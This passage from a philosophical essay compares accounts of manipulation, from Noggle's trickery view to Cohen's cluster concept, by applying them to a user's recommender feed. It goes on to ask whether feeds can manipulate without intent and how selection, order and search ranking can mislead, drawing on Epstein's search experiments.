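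That answer doesn't settle whether quiet demotion is manipulation, because it is unclear which reasons matter there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists objective, subjective, moral and prudential reasons, among others, and says that this approach is hard to assess until somebody chooses between them. A campaigner who wants to know the worst his opponents say has a reason to see their insults, but as a citizen who has to live alongside those opponents, he may be better off not seeing the insults.

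### Influence that leads a person astray

Noggle defines manipulation as trying to get someone's beliefs, desires or emotions to fall short of the ideals that govern them. In his 1996 example, a couple, Jack and Jill, are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jill is worried that her employer is about to lay people off. Jack tells her nothing false, but he brings up the layoffs because an anxious Jill will be easier to bully into visiting his family.

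Noggle holds that people's beliefs should be true, and that people should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to the matter at hand. Their strongest desire should be for what they believe they have most reason to do. Their emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to things to the extent that those things are relevant. Jack breaks this last rule, because the layoffs have nothing to do with the holidays.

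Philosophers often group this account with similar ones as trickery accounts. In Claudia Mills's narrower version, the manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", or faulty arguments disguised as sound. Anne Barnhill's account is close to Noggle's, but she adds that the influence must be direct and that falling short must be against the person's interests, either typically or in the circumstances.

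Noggle's account is especially useful for feeds because it includes the rule that attention should go to what matters, and a recommender system works mostly by directing attention. Under this rule, a true statement can be a red herring and an omission can be manipulative. One of his examples is a charity that doesn't mention how much of each donation goes on salaries and other overheads, and the one-sided stories are similar. The diet advert resembles Jack's remark, since Ruth's mood makes her weight seem more important than it is.

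Noggle also counts temptation as manipulation, because the tempter tries to give someone a desire that conflicts with that person's judgement. Autoplay therefore qualifies if its designers knew that it would keep users watching after they had decided to stop. Autoplay doesn't fit Mills's definition, because nobody offers users any reason, good or bad, to watch another video.

Noggle judges all these ideals by what the influencer believes, just as lying depends on what the speaker believes. If the platform's staff sincerely think insults distract users from what matters, quietly demoting insults is an attempt to help them. But by the same rule, staff who honestly thought stories about overspending were irrelevant to the tram would not be manipulating Ruth by leaving them out. Noggle accepts such results, and says that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't a manipulator, though he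 may be worse than one. Others, including Jason Hanna, ask instead whether the resulting belief or emotion is actually faulty.

Peer pressure is the hardest case for trickery accounts. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Taylor, who can't afford much rent and takes a room in a fraternity house where everyone drinks heavily. He hates drinking but joins in to keep his place. If he would otherwise lose it, he has no false belief, and his anxiety fits the facts. Ruth may also be right that her friends will notice.

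Noggle's best reply comes from his discussion of sulking. Hansel sulks about where to have dinner, although it is Gretel's turn to choose, so that she will give his wishes more weight than she should. Peer pressure often works the same way, by making other people's approval seem too important. But the influence still looks manipulative when nobody has exaggerated anything and the threatened consequence is exactly as bad as the person thinks.

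### Influence that makes refusal costly

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) start from cases of pressure, such as a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but he agrees because refusing would be awkward and might spoil the relationship. The patient could refuse without overwhelming difficulty, so this isn't coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King call such cases between persuasion and coercion manipulation.

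Their account easily covers nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail, which need neither secrecy nor false beliefs. It makes the friends' approval the clearest of the six cases and rules out the diet advert, because Ruth loses nothing by scrolling past it. Autoplay hardly counts as pressure either, since she can stop it by pressing a button.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Iago is a counterexample to the stronger claim that all manipulation is pressure, because he plants a handkerchief where it will mislead Othello and doesn't threaten him.

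A more serious objection is that some pressure isn't manipulative. Your neighbour might tell you plainly that he will stop lending you his ladder unless you start returning it on time. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition can exclude him, because it treats pressure as manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the other person unable to resist. The badges would then be manipulative if the platform is exploiting Ruth's dread of exclusion, but not if it is just telling her what her friends support.

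Rudinow counted both deception and playing on a weakness as manipulation. Either-or definitions like this fit more of the examples than definitions based on trickery alone or pressure alone. But they don't explain why we use the same word for two such different things.

### Mistakes, including weakness of will

In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. Trickery does this by producing faulty beliefs, emotions or patterns of attention. Pressure, he argues, works when and because it leads someone to act against her own better judgement (akrasia, or weakness of will). For example, a parent worn down by nagging may buy a phone while still thinking that he shouldn't.

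This account fits autoplay well. Ruth believes she ought to sleep, and the next video takes advantage of a common tendency to choose a lesser good over a greater one. If she reconsiders during the second video and sensibly decides to stay up, she makes no mistake, so the same countdown can manipulate her one evening but not another. A platform that records only her viewing time couldn't tell which evening was which.

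Whether the friends' approval manipulates Ruth also depends on what she thinks. If she adds the badge while believing she shouldn't, the pressure has led her to make the mistake of acting against her own judgment. But she may have decided that the campaign is harmless and that standing with her friends matters more than her doubts, in which case she hasn't made that mistake.

It is hard to say whether quiet demotion involves a mistake at all. Ruth may come to believe that supporters of the other party are politer than they are. But a feed that ranked insults highly because they attract comments could have led her to believe they are ruder than they are. Whether demotion introduces a mistake or removes one depends on which feed we compare it with.

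The case of the patient with the difficult doctor does not fit this account easily. He may need the doctor's goodwill for years, so taking the drug may be sensible, yet the doctor still seems to manipulate him. Noggle could reply that when giving in is wise, the pressure is more like a mild threat than manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether people will find the claim about weakness of will convincing.

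Looking for manipulation by looking for mistakes also carries a risk. Sarah Skwire accused the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller of contempt for poorer people's decisions, because she thought they were too quick to blame manipulators for purchases they considered irrational. With autoplay, this risk is much smaller if the standard is Ruth's own judgement about when to sleep than if it is a regulator's view of how a sensible person spends an evening.

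### A concept without sharp boundaries

Shlomo Cohen doubts that any list of conditions will work. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, a chapter of his 2025 book, Cohen says that the essence of manipulation is treating other people as if they were machines. He regards this as a metaphor, and how well it fits depends on several features, none of which is necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they include:

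- an intention to influence someone in this machine-like way
- getting into the person's head
- exploiting psychological weaknesses
- a lack of transparency
- effects that the person doesn't want
- a departure from what people would expect in the situation

Manipulation is what philosophers call a cluster concept. The more of these features an influence has, and the more strongly it has them, the closer it comes to a clear case of manipulation.

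The diet advert has nearly all the features. The one-sided stories lack transparency, and they depart further from what Ruth expects if she relies on the feed for news. Autoplay exploits a weakness and has an effect she doesn't want, but it is visible and familiar. The friends' approval is similar, though some users will be glad of the information. Quiet demotion isn't transparent but has few of the other features, and the opposing article has hardly any.

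Unlike most philosophers, Cohen thinks manipulation isn't typically bad. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* (2026), Cohen calls it a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate when reasoning with them would fail or make matters worse. Quietly demoting posts could be a large-scale example, like a host seating two quarrelling guests at opposite ends of the table. Cohen can call this manipulation without implying that the platform did anything wrong.

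Cohen's account of manipulation has no necessary conditions, so a single counterexample can't refute it. The main complaint is that it counts so much everyday tact as manipulation that the word loses most of its force as an accusation. Cohen's best defence is that the concept itself is blurred, so a sharp definition would misdescribe it. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online Manipulation*, adapt a comparison with mountains, which geologists can study even though no exact conditions determine what counts as one. A vague definition may be more of a problem for an official who has to decide whether a platform may keep its autoplay.

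### How the verdicts compare

The table shows whether the case counts as manipulation under each account. "Bypassing reason" refers to the looser reading, and "trickery" to Noggle's 1996 version. The entries for the cluster concept are matters of degree.

| Account | Opposing article | One-sided stories | Diet advert | Autoplay | Friends' approval | Quiet demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert influence | No | Probably | Yes | No | Only if the selection of friends is hidden | Probably |
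| Bypassing reason | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the wish to fit in moves her | Yes |
| Failing to track reasons | Renzo no, Gorin possibly | Yes | Yes | Probably | If she gives approval too much weight | Depends which reasons count |
| Trickery | No | Yes, unless the staff think the omitted stories irrelevant | Yes | Yes, if the staff know she means to stop | Not if the social cost is real | Not if the staff are sincere |
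| Pressure | No | No | No | Hardly | Yes, or only if it targets a weakness | No |
| Mistake | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she still thinks she should stop | Only if she acts against her judgement | Depends on the comparison feed |
| Cluster concept | Hardly | To a large extent | Very strongly | Partly | Partly | Slightly |

The diet advert is manipulation on every account except pressure, and only Gorin's account gives any reason to doubt that the opposing article is free of manipulation. On most accounts the one-sided stories are also manipulative, even though every story is true. Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation, but their accounts largely agree on these cases, including two techniques that need no false statements.

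The accounts differ most on autoplay, the friends' approval and quiet demotion. Autoplay is open but can make Ruth act against her own judgement, while quiet demotion is hidden but may improve her judgement. Demotion is therefore more likely to count as manipulation on an account based on secrecy, and autoplay on one based on mistakes.

The disagreement over autoplay matters more for autonomy. If autoplay kept Ruth up every night despite her settled plan to sleep, a full explanation wouldn't remove the damage, just as it wouldn't with Alice's concert adverts.

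### Whether one definition is needed

Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation*, doubts that one definition can cover every case. His test cases include a feed that learns to maximise engagement until some users seem addicted, and a campaign advert that uses accurate quotations out of context. A summary of his chapter *Defining Manipulation* (2025) gives a working definition of manipulation as influence that doesn't respect someone's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He also proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, and thinks an approximate definition is enough to identify the forms that governments should regulate.

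Barnhill came to a similar view in 2022. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that sort of influence is objectionable. We could object to the diet advert because it exploits a low mood that Ruth doesn't know the system has detected, and to autoplay because it takes advantage of her weak will after she has decided to stop. Two people could accept both objections and still disagree about whether autoplay is manipulation.

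One reason to keep looking for a definition is moral. Jongepier and Klenk observe that if no element is common to every case of manipulation, there can't be one moral reason against all of them. Calling a feed manipulative then wouldn't explain what was wrong with it. Noggle thinks he has found a definition that covers every case, while Cohen argues that no set of exact conditions could. De Marco and Davies, introducing *Manipulation: A Debate* (2026), scheduled an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026 and responses from four other philosophers for March 2027.

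Barnhill's approach seems the better one for judging feeds for now, because a single label would hide differences between the six cases. Critics have to do more under this approach, since they must name the feature they object to and explain why it is a fault. The approach also makes it harder for a platform to defend autoplay by pointing out that everyone can see the countdown.

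## Whether a feed can manipulate without intent, and whether that costs autonomy

The verdicts on Ruth's feed assumed that platform staff had chosen each arrangement knowing how it would work. For most of what a feed shows, nobody has done that. A trained model sets the order, and no employee looks at what a particular user gets. Critics may still want to say that the feed manipulates people. Their argument would go roughly like this:

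1. Feeds steer users by means other than giving them reasons.
2. Such steering is manipulation, even if no person intended it.
3. Manipulation undermines autonomy.
4. Therefore, feeds undermine autonomy.

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, find an argument of much the same shape in the work of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, and say that more and more researchers are making it. (Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, so they would not accept the second premise as it stands.)

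The first premise is true of only part of what a feed does. When Ruth's feed shows her a good article about trams, it gives her reasons. But a post's place in a list is not a reason for anything, and neither is the timing of an advert. Since a recommender system mostly contributes selection, order and timing, we can accept the premise in this limited form. The other two premises are much more doubtful.

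### Looking for an intention

In Graff's example, Alice bought concert tickets after party photos on Sharely left her dissatisfied with her evenings at home. If manipulation requires that someone intended to exploit her dissatisfaction, it is hard to say who did. Graff considers Sharely's parent company, its employees and the algorithm, and finds a problem with attributing the intention to any of them.

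Philosophers disagree about whether a company can intend anything. Most who have analysed group intentions trace them to the intentions of individuals. We could instead credit a company with whatever intention best explains its decisions and statements, but companies control their statements carefully, so these are poor evidence. The intentions these statements reveal are also often too general. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), point to Google's advice that developers who want more revenue should consider several ways of making money from an app. Graff replies that we can't learn from this what kinds of influence Google uses to make money.

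The staff may not intend to manipulate anyone either. One engineer builds a model that predicts clicks, another decides how often adverts appear, and a manager sets a revenue target. Each could truthfully say that they never thought about insecure people at home in the evening. Graff, following Van de Poel and Royakkers, argues that an organisation can be in a position to foresee a harm that no individual in it could reasonably have foreseen. In such a case, no individual can have intended the harm.

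Philosophers dispute whether software can have intentions, so Graff thinks that people who want to restrain platforms shouldn't rest their case on the claim that it can.

Intentions are sometimes easier to find than this suggests. Nys and Engelen quote Facebook's founding president, who said in 2017 that the company had set out to take up as many of its users' waking hours as it could by "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology". His statement concerns the design of the site as a whole, and doesn't show that anyone meant to catch a particular user in a low mood.

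Nearly every commercial platform intends to keep people watching and clicking, but possibly nobody at Sharely intends to make them decide badly. Whether Sharely manipulates Alice therefore depends on how much intention manipulation requires.

### Recklessness and indifference

Marcia Baron argues that manipulators need not intend to lead anyone astray. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks it is enough that they aim to get someone to do what they want and are reckless about how they do it. Manipulators also need not be aware of their aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who give her too little attention. Joan doesn't consciously want to make them feel guilty, but she is plausibly trying to. Someone who thinks manipulation must be conscious can deny that Joan is manipulative, though many people would find this hard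 to believe.

Michael Klenk's account is similar. In his 2021 definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons she has to do so. Even if he believes that she has excellent reasons, he manipulates her unless he chose the method because it would show them to her. Klenk discusses notifications from Headspace, a meditation app. They are manipulative if the designers, wanting people to use the app more, would have chosen the same notifications even if these gave users no reason to be mindful.

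Sharely probably fails this test. It measures viewing time and clicks, so it would have kept the photos and the advert in that order whether or not they gave Alice a reason to go out. Klenk originally called this attitude carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because "carelessness" made people think of someone lazy, and many manipulators plan very carefully.

One objection is that the definition covers too much, since few sellers choose their methods in order to reveal buyers' reasons. Klenk accepts that a great many economic interactions count as manipulative, but replies that manipulation in his sense isn't always wrong.

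Another difficulty is that the definition still requires someone with an aim. Klenk once argued that software might be manipulative precisely because it cannot care about people's reasons. By 2022, Klenk was no longer sure, because something that cannot care may not be the kind of thing that can be manipulative. We don't accuse a rock of showing too little concern, for example. It therefore seems better to accuse the company of indifference, rather than the software.

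Nys and Engelen hold that there is no manipulation without intention. They argue that accounts based only on the means of influence count far too many cases as manipulation. Yawning is contagious and bypasses reason, but a man who yawns on a train isn't manipulating the other passengers. They treat online platforms as tools, like billboards, so the relevant intentions belong to the designers, as a billboard's belong to the advertiser. They think the designers' intentions fit Baron's description, because the designers want profitable behaviour from users and have too little regard for their autonomy.

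This seems the best reply for someone who thinks that manipulation requires a state of mind. Graff's complaint that a company's known aims are too general has less force here, because recklessness supplies the specificity those aims lack. But critics then need evidence of recklessness. If Sharely's researchers found that the photos worked by making insecure people spend money, and the company changed nothing, it would clearly be reckless. If the company regularly looked for such patterns and removed the ones it found, the charge would be hard to sustain, even if the model had learned another pattern that nobody noticed. This means that one company could be manipulating Alice while another company that showed her exactly the same feed was not.

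### Manipulation without a state of mind

That result is awkward if our concern is what happens to Alice. Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson explore an account based on the influence instead of the influencer's mind. They recognise that if we only dropped the mental requirement, too many things would count as manipulation. In their example, Jane is superstitious about stepping on cracks in the pavement. She mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack, becomes anxious and avoids it. The mud has given her a false belief and a fear that doesn't fit the facts, but it hasn't manipulated her.

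They therefore add that a feature of something manipulates people only if the feature exists or occurs partly because it tends to influence them in that way. The mud on the pavement frightens people like Jane, but that isn't why it's there, so it doesn't manipulate her. Joan sends her presents partly because they tend to make neglectful relatives feel guilty, so she can count as a manipulator whatever she consciously intends. Sharely's system showed Alice the photos before the advert because that order tended to produce clicks from people like her, so its ranking can count as manipulative too.

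This condition is necessary but not sufficient. A teacher may use a diagram because it tends to help pupils understand, and that isn't manipulation. Pepp and colleagues suggest combining their condition with an account of what makes an influence bad, such as Anne Barnhill's, on which the influenced person falls short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion. For Alice to have been manipulated, the order must have produced clicks by, for example, making her evenings at home seem worse than they were. The same training would also show a French lesson to someone who clicks because she wants to learn French. We therefore can't tell which of a company's recommendations are manipulative just from knowing that it trained its system on clicks.

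Graff thinks this account is a step in the right direction, but objects that it is often impossible to explain the outputs of a complex network. He is probably right about individual recommendations. The objection is weaker for general patterns, because researchers can change what groups of users see and observe how they respond without tracing the network's calculations.

Pepp and colleagues also give a practical argument for adopting a concept of manipulation without intention, even if it isn't quite the ordinary one. A law that depended on intention would require officials to make unreliable judgements about what people were thinking. The condition about why an influence exists also identifies influences that are likely to recur. A ranking pattern that persists because it succeeds in influencing people will keep influencing them, whereas streaks of mud rarely mislead the same way twice,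 so regulating them would be pointless.

Other philosophers prefer to keep the ordinary concept of manipulation. Sven Nyholm suggests that technologies without intentions exert "manipulation-like" influence. On his view, the second premise would be false as worded, but a similar premise could be true.

Whether we call a feed manipulative matters less for autonomy than for blame. Klenk asks us to imagine a version of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg. Othello still forms the same false belief about Desdemona in the same way, and whatever was wrong with his state of mind in the original still seems wrong. So someone who thinks manipulation requires intention can deny that the feed is manipulative and still worry about what it does to Alice.

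### Whether manipulation always reduces autonomy

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum say that manipulation undermines autonomy because it can lead people towards ends they haven't chosen and can lead them to act for reasons that aren't authentically theirs. Klenk and Hancock agree that online technology may reduce autonomy, but object to treating this as part of what manipulation means. We know without checking that a bachelor is unmarried, but they think we have to check whether manipulation has reduced someone's autonomy, just as we have to check whether a bottle is plastic even if most bottles are.

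They support this with a story about an app called Breakthrough. Its inventor, Johannes, values autonomy above everything and wants to free people from social expectations. The app reminds users of their goals, points out where convention may have shaped those goals, and prompts users to reconsider them. Cordula uses it constantly. She drops several old friends because the friendships now seem merely conventional, and devotes herself to training for a triathlon. She responds well to reasons and fully endorses her new life. Klenk and Hancock think she is autonomous on the leading accounts of autonomy, but that the app has an overpowering and illegitimate influence on her and seems to manipulate her.

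The example isn't very convincing. If the app only reminds Cordula of her goals and invites her to reflect, it is unclear why this is manipulation and not good advice taken too far. If its influence is overpowering, we may doubt that her endorsement is her own. Anyone who thinks that manipulation always reduces autonomy can therefore reply, depending on the details, either that the app doesn't manipulate Cordula or that it does reduce her autonomy.

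Klenk and Hancock's more general argument is stronger. Whenever someone endorses an action, we can ask how she came to endorse it, and then how she came to accept her grounds for endorsing it. She could have been manipulated at any point in this history. If a single instance were enough to destroy her autonomy, hardly anyone would be autonomous. So an account of autonomy has to allow that people can be autonomous despite some manipulation in their past.

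A defender can accept this and still say that each instance of manipulation reduces autonomy somewhat. A woman whose friend once manipulated her into trying yoga may now be fully autonomous in practising it, although her decision to try it was less autonomous. This reply distinguishes the autonomy of a single decision from the autonomy of a whole life. It also weakens the conclusion about feeds, because a feed could make many small decisions less autonomous without making anyone's life much less autonomous.

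Sarah Buss made a different objection in 2005, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in two parts. She denies that manipulators take away people's power to choose, because they usually rely on people to make their own choices. She also denies that an autonomous person would rationally refuse to be manipulated. People manipulate each other all the time, often harmlessly, and romantic love may even require some manipulation.

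The obvious answer is that autonomy involves more than making a choice. Someone who buys a ticket because of a false advert makes the choice, but she is less able to achieve the goals she has set herself. The same could be true of someone whose mood makes an option look better than it is. Defenders can also say that manipulation isn't wrongful if an autonomous person would agree to it, as in courtship. Many people open a feed wanting to be amused or moved, and would happily agree to a little trickery for that purpose, but it is harder to believe that they would agree to adverts timed for their worst evenings.

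The hardest cases for the third premise are those where manipulation protects someone's autonomous decision. In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. A feed could do something similar by quietly moving the partner's holiday photos to where she won't see them. Tonya does what she had decided to do, and she will probably have more autonomy afterwards.

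Defenders have several replies:

- They can say that manipulation which protects autonomy isn't wrong at all, but many people feel that Irving should still have preferred an honest method if one was available.
- They can say that Irving reduces Tonya's autonomy for the moment in order to increase it overall, which explains both why his action is regrettable and why it is justified.
- Susser and colleagues say that well-meant manipulation still harms the process of deciding. They compare it to a lifelong bad habit that vanishes overnight. Its owner would be glad, but also confused and suspicious, because he wouldn't understand the change in himself.
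- Massimo Renzo says that even a manipulator who helps someone reach her own goal imposes an end on her, because he doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

The distinction between momentary and overall autonomy seems the most useful of these for feeds, where a single influence is usually slight. Renzo's reply explains why Tonya could complain of disrespect, but disrespect is different from a loss of autonomy.

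Nys and Engelen also doubt that manipulation always reduces autonomy. They describe a person's deeper commitments as a perimeter within which many choices are equally her own. If a company knows that a woman who loves running needs new shoes and steers her towards its brand, she hasn't acted against anything she cares about. A fitness app might even use the same techniques to get her to go on the extra run she had planned. Nys and Engelen think something is still wrong in such cases, because the company cares about her autonomy only as far as it is profitable. On their account, this is a fault in the company's attitude rather than a loss of autonomy.

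### The two premises pull against each other

How closely manipulation is tied to loss of autonomy depends on how we define manipulation. On Renzo's definition, a manipulator tries to make someone respond worse to her reasons, so if he succeeds, she almost automatically loses some autonomy on that occasion. On Klenk's definition, she may lose none, because a method chosen with complete indifference to whether it shows her good reasons can still happen to show her an excellent one.

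This is a serious problem for the argument about feeds. Under Klenk's broad definition, it is fairly easy to show that platforms manipulate people, but that kind of manipulation may not harm their autonomy. A narrower definition does imply harm, but critics must then show that a feed makes users respond worse to their reasons before they can call it manipulative. The account that Pepp and colleagues build on Barnhill's also requires critics to show this, although it doesn't require intention. Using the broad definition to establish the second premise and the narrow one to establish the third would be equivocation.

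Critics can repair the argument by weakening it to the claim that feeds influence people in ways that often reduce autonomy, and then providing evidence of how often and by how much. Klenk and Hancock recommend such empirical work, including research on what makes people feel that technology has compromised their autonomy. Those feelings would be useful evidence, though people can resent an influence that did them no harm or fail to notice a harmful one.

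### Whether the wrong lies in other rights

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right, not because it is manipulation. If she is correct, asking whether a feed is manipulative won't tell us what is wrong with it.

Gibert's view fits some of Ruth's cases well. An objection to the diet advert might be about privacy, since the platform worked out her mood without asking her. An advert with a false claim might violate a right not to be deceived. It is harder to say what right autoplay infringes when Ruth can see the countdown and stop it. Gibert could say that autoplay does her no wrong. She could also propose a right not to have one's weakness of will exploited, but her critics ask for rights that we have independent grounds to believe in, and this one looks designed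 to fit the case. If the right is a right to govern one's own life, autonomy is part of the explanation after all.

Klenk also appeals to injustice, but to explain what manipulation is. He thinks someone's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. He borrows David Enoch's case of a hostage in a cellar who has nothing to do but play a piano and comes to love playing. Her captivity is unjust and helped cause her love of the piano, but Klenk denies that the desire is manipulated, because she would have developed it in similar circumstances without the injustice. He suspects that people can be manipulated in this sense while remaining fully autonomous.

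Neither view shows that feeds have no effect on autonomy. Gibert's view is about what makes manipulation wrong, and a platform might reduce someone's autonomy without violating any of her rights. It might also violate her privacy without affecting any of her decisions.

### Graff's alternative: putting autonomy at risk

Graff proposes judging feeds by their risk to autonomy rather than by whether they are manipulative. On his "autonomy risk view", an online influence is wrongful if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and whoever exerts it could refrain. The wrong is *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations may outweigh it. He compares it to negligence: a housing company that lets a building decay until it falls on the tenants is negligent whether or not it wanted to hurt them.

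On this view, critics no longer need to find an intention. It is enough that Sharely's parent company knew or should have known what its system might do to vulnerable users. Critics also do not have to settle what manipulation is, since Graff takes no position on whether the influence counts as manipulation. They can examine the effects on users directly, which is where the argument about manipulation was leading anyway.

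Graff also thinks that critics needn't prove that a particular person lost autonomy. A landlord who exposes tenants to asbestos wrongs them even if they never fall ill, and even if nobody can tell whether asbestos caused a particular cancer. Similarly, Alice wouldn't have to prove that a different feed would have led her to study French that evening.

Nys and Engelen object to accounts based on the effects of influence because these seem to assume that people would otherwise decide rationally, when in fact people are subject to accidental and non-rational influences everywhere. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees. A platform doesn't have to leave its users perfectly autonomous, but it shouldn't be highly likely to make them substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be. He believes feeds add to this risk because they target individual weaknesses in ways that everyday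 encounters don't.

This answers the objection in principle, but it makes his case depend on a comparison that he leaves to future research. We know that asbestos is dangerous because researchers have compared people exposed to it with people who weren't. Without such evidence, the landlord's tenants would have no complaint about risk. Critics of feeds need equivalent evidence that users of a ranked feed respond worse to their reasons, or abandon their plans more often, than similar people with a comparison feed. They need the comparison because a chronological feed might also have shown Alice party photos on a Saturday night, followed by an advert.

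They also need to show that the effect is large enough to matter and that the company could have predicted it. Graff's requirement that the company could refrain rules out few cases, because a company can nearly always switch off a ranking system. Ordinary judgements of negligence also consider how burdensome a precaution would be and what people would lose by it. If a change to the ranking protected Alice's French but hid a language course from ten other people who wanted one, its effect on autonomy would be mixed.

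Graff says that certain features of a platform's algorithms should "ring alarm bells", but that the alarm may turn out to be false. Training a system to maximise clicks while it tracks users' moods seems reason enough to investigate a platform, and perhaps to make it share the data needed to do so. But showing that the platform has wronged its users would take evidence of how the feed affects their decisions.

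## How selection, order and timing can mislead without a false statement

A ranker can leave someone with a badly mistaken view while showing her only true items, because it controls which items she sees, in what order, how often and when. Knowing how a feed could damage people's decisions in this way makes it easier to look for evidence that it does.

### Ten true reports about trams

Suppose there are ten accurate reports about tram lines in other cities, five favourable and five unfavourable. Ruth, whose city is planning a line, initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it would be worth building. Each report is twice as likely to appear if the side it supports is right as if that side is wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, she should double the odds on the tram for each favourable report and halve them for each unfavourable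 one. If she reads all ten, the five doublings and five halvings cancel out, and she is back at 50 per cent.

Suppose her feed shows her four favourable reports and one unfavourable one. If she treats these as a fair sample, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ½, or 8 to 1, and she should be about 89 per cent (8/9) sure that the tram is worth building. Every report is true and her arithmetic is correct, so her only mistake is treating the reports as a fair sample.

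What she ought to conclude depends on the rule that picked them. Suppose she knows that there are ten reports but not how they divide, and that each had a two-thirds chance of being favourable if the tram is worth building and a one-third chance if it isn't. The same five reports then support very different conclusions:

| How the feed picks five reports | What Ruth should believe if she knows the rule |
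|---|---|
| At random | 89% |
| Four favourable and one unfavourable, whenever the ten include that many of each | 69% |
| Favourable ones first, with unfavourable ones only to fill the remaining places | 20% |

In the second row, Ruth learns only that the ten reports included at least four favourable ones and one unfavourable one. That happens 96 per cent of the time if the tram is worth building and 44 per cent of the time if it isn't, so the odds rise to about 2.2 to 1. In the third row, the feed must have run out of favourable reports after four, so the five she hasn't seen are all unfavourable. If the feed could always find four favourable reports and one unfavourable one, perhaps because it draws on thousands of reports and Ruth once lingered on a tram video, the mixture reflects her behaviour and is no evidence about the tram, so she should stay at 50 per cent.

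Users rarely know the rule that selects and orders their feed. X doesn't publish its weights, the ranking depends on each person's history, and nothing on the screen shows that a report is missing. A newspaper reader who knows that the owner builds trams can at least guess which way the coverage of trams leans, and correct for it.

People also do some of the selecting themselves, through the searches they enter. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) studied platforms including Google and ChatGPT, on topics from health to finance. They found that biased searches, combined with algorithms that optimise narrowly for relevance, can reinforce what people already believe. Changing the algorithm helped more than trying to change how users search.

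Showing equal numbers of reports from each side can still mislead. If nine of the ten reports were favourable, seeing all ten would make Ruth more than 99 per cent sure, while seeing one from each side would leave her at 50 per cent. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, cite a real case of this kind. Sander van der Linden and colleagues told people that 97 per cent of climate experts accept human-caused climate change, and also showed them a petition against that view with 31,000 signatures, supposedly from scientists. The two messages cancelled out, so people's estimates of the scientific consensus did not change significantly.

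### What search experiments show about order

Order can have the same effect as selection. Suppose all ten reports appear in one list, with the five favourable ones first. A reader who finishes the list should end at 50 per cent, but one who stops halfway and takes what she has read as a fair sample will end at 97 per cent.

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested the effect of order in a 2015 study, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate. Participants chose between candidates, spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine, and chose again. Within each experiment, everyone could open the same web pages, and only the order differed between groups. In the two-candidate experiments, one group saw pages favouring one candidate first, another saw pages favouring the rival first, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

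Three laboratory experiments in San Diego, each with 102 people, used the 2010 Australian election, which the participants knew almost nothing about. A larger online experiment gave 2,100 Americans the same choice. The last experiment recruited 2,150 undecided voters in India who were choosing among three well-known politicians during the 2014 national election. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, later used the same method on people without strong views about artificial intelligence, fracking or the origins of sexual orientation. The table leaves out the control groups.

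| Experiment | People shown a biased order | Chose the favoured side before | Chose it after | Increase as published | Net change as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, three experiments together | 204 | 91 | 136 | 37% to 63% | 22 points |
| US online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 points |
| India | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 points |
| Artificial intelligence | 246 | 124 | 155 | 25.0% | 12.6 points |
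| Fracking | 286 | 136 | 178 | 30.9% | 14.7 points |
| Sexual orientation | 252 | 135 | 159 | 17.8% | 9.5 points |

The published percentages are easy to misread because they give the growth in the number of people choosing the favoured side, relative to the number who chose it beforehand. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that this measure combines the effects of pushing people in opposite directions, although a real manipulator would push in only one. She puts the effect in India at 2 to 4 per cent of voters, depending on the candidate. She also objects that Epstein and Robertson ignored the drift towards one candidate in their control groups. Ignoring it changes the estimated effect on each candidate but makes little difference to the averages in the last column, because the drift adds to one group's change and subtracts from the other's.

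Two larger figures from the study deserve less trust. The claim that biased rankings can shift 20 per cent or more of undecided voters depends on excluding 56 Indian participants who had moved against the bias, which inevitably makes the effect look bigger. The often-repeated figure of 80 per cent comes from moderate Republicans in the US online experiment, one of many subgroups that Epstein and Robertson examined. Zweig points out that examining many subgroups will probably produce an extreme result by chance.

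Few participants noticed the bias once the researchers had disguised it by moving one opposing result near the top. In the US online experiment, the 120 who did notice moved at least as far as everyone else. The group is too small to show that noticing makes people more susceptible, but there is no sign that it protected them. (The researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" people, so they probably missed some who noticed.)

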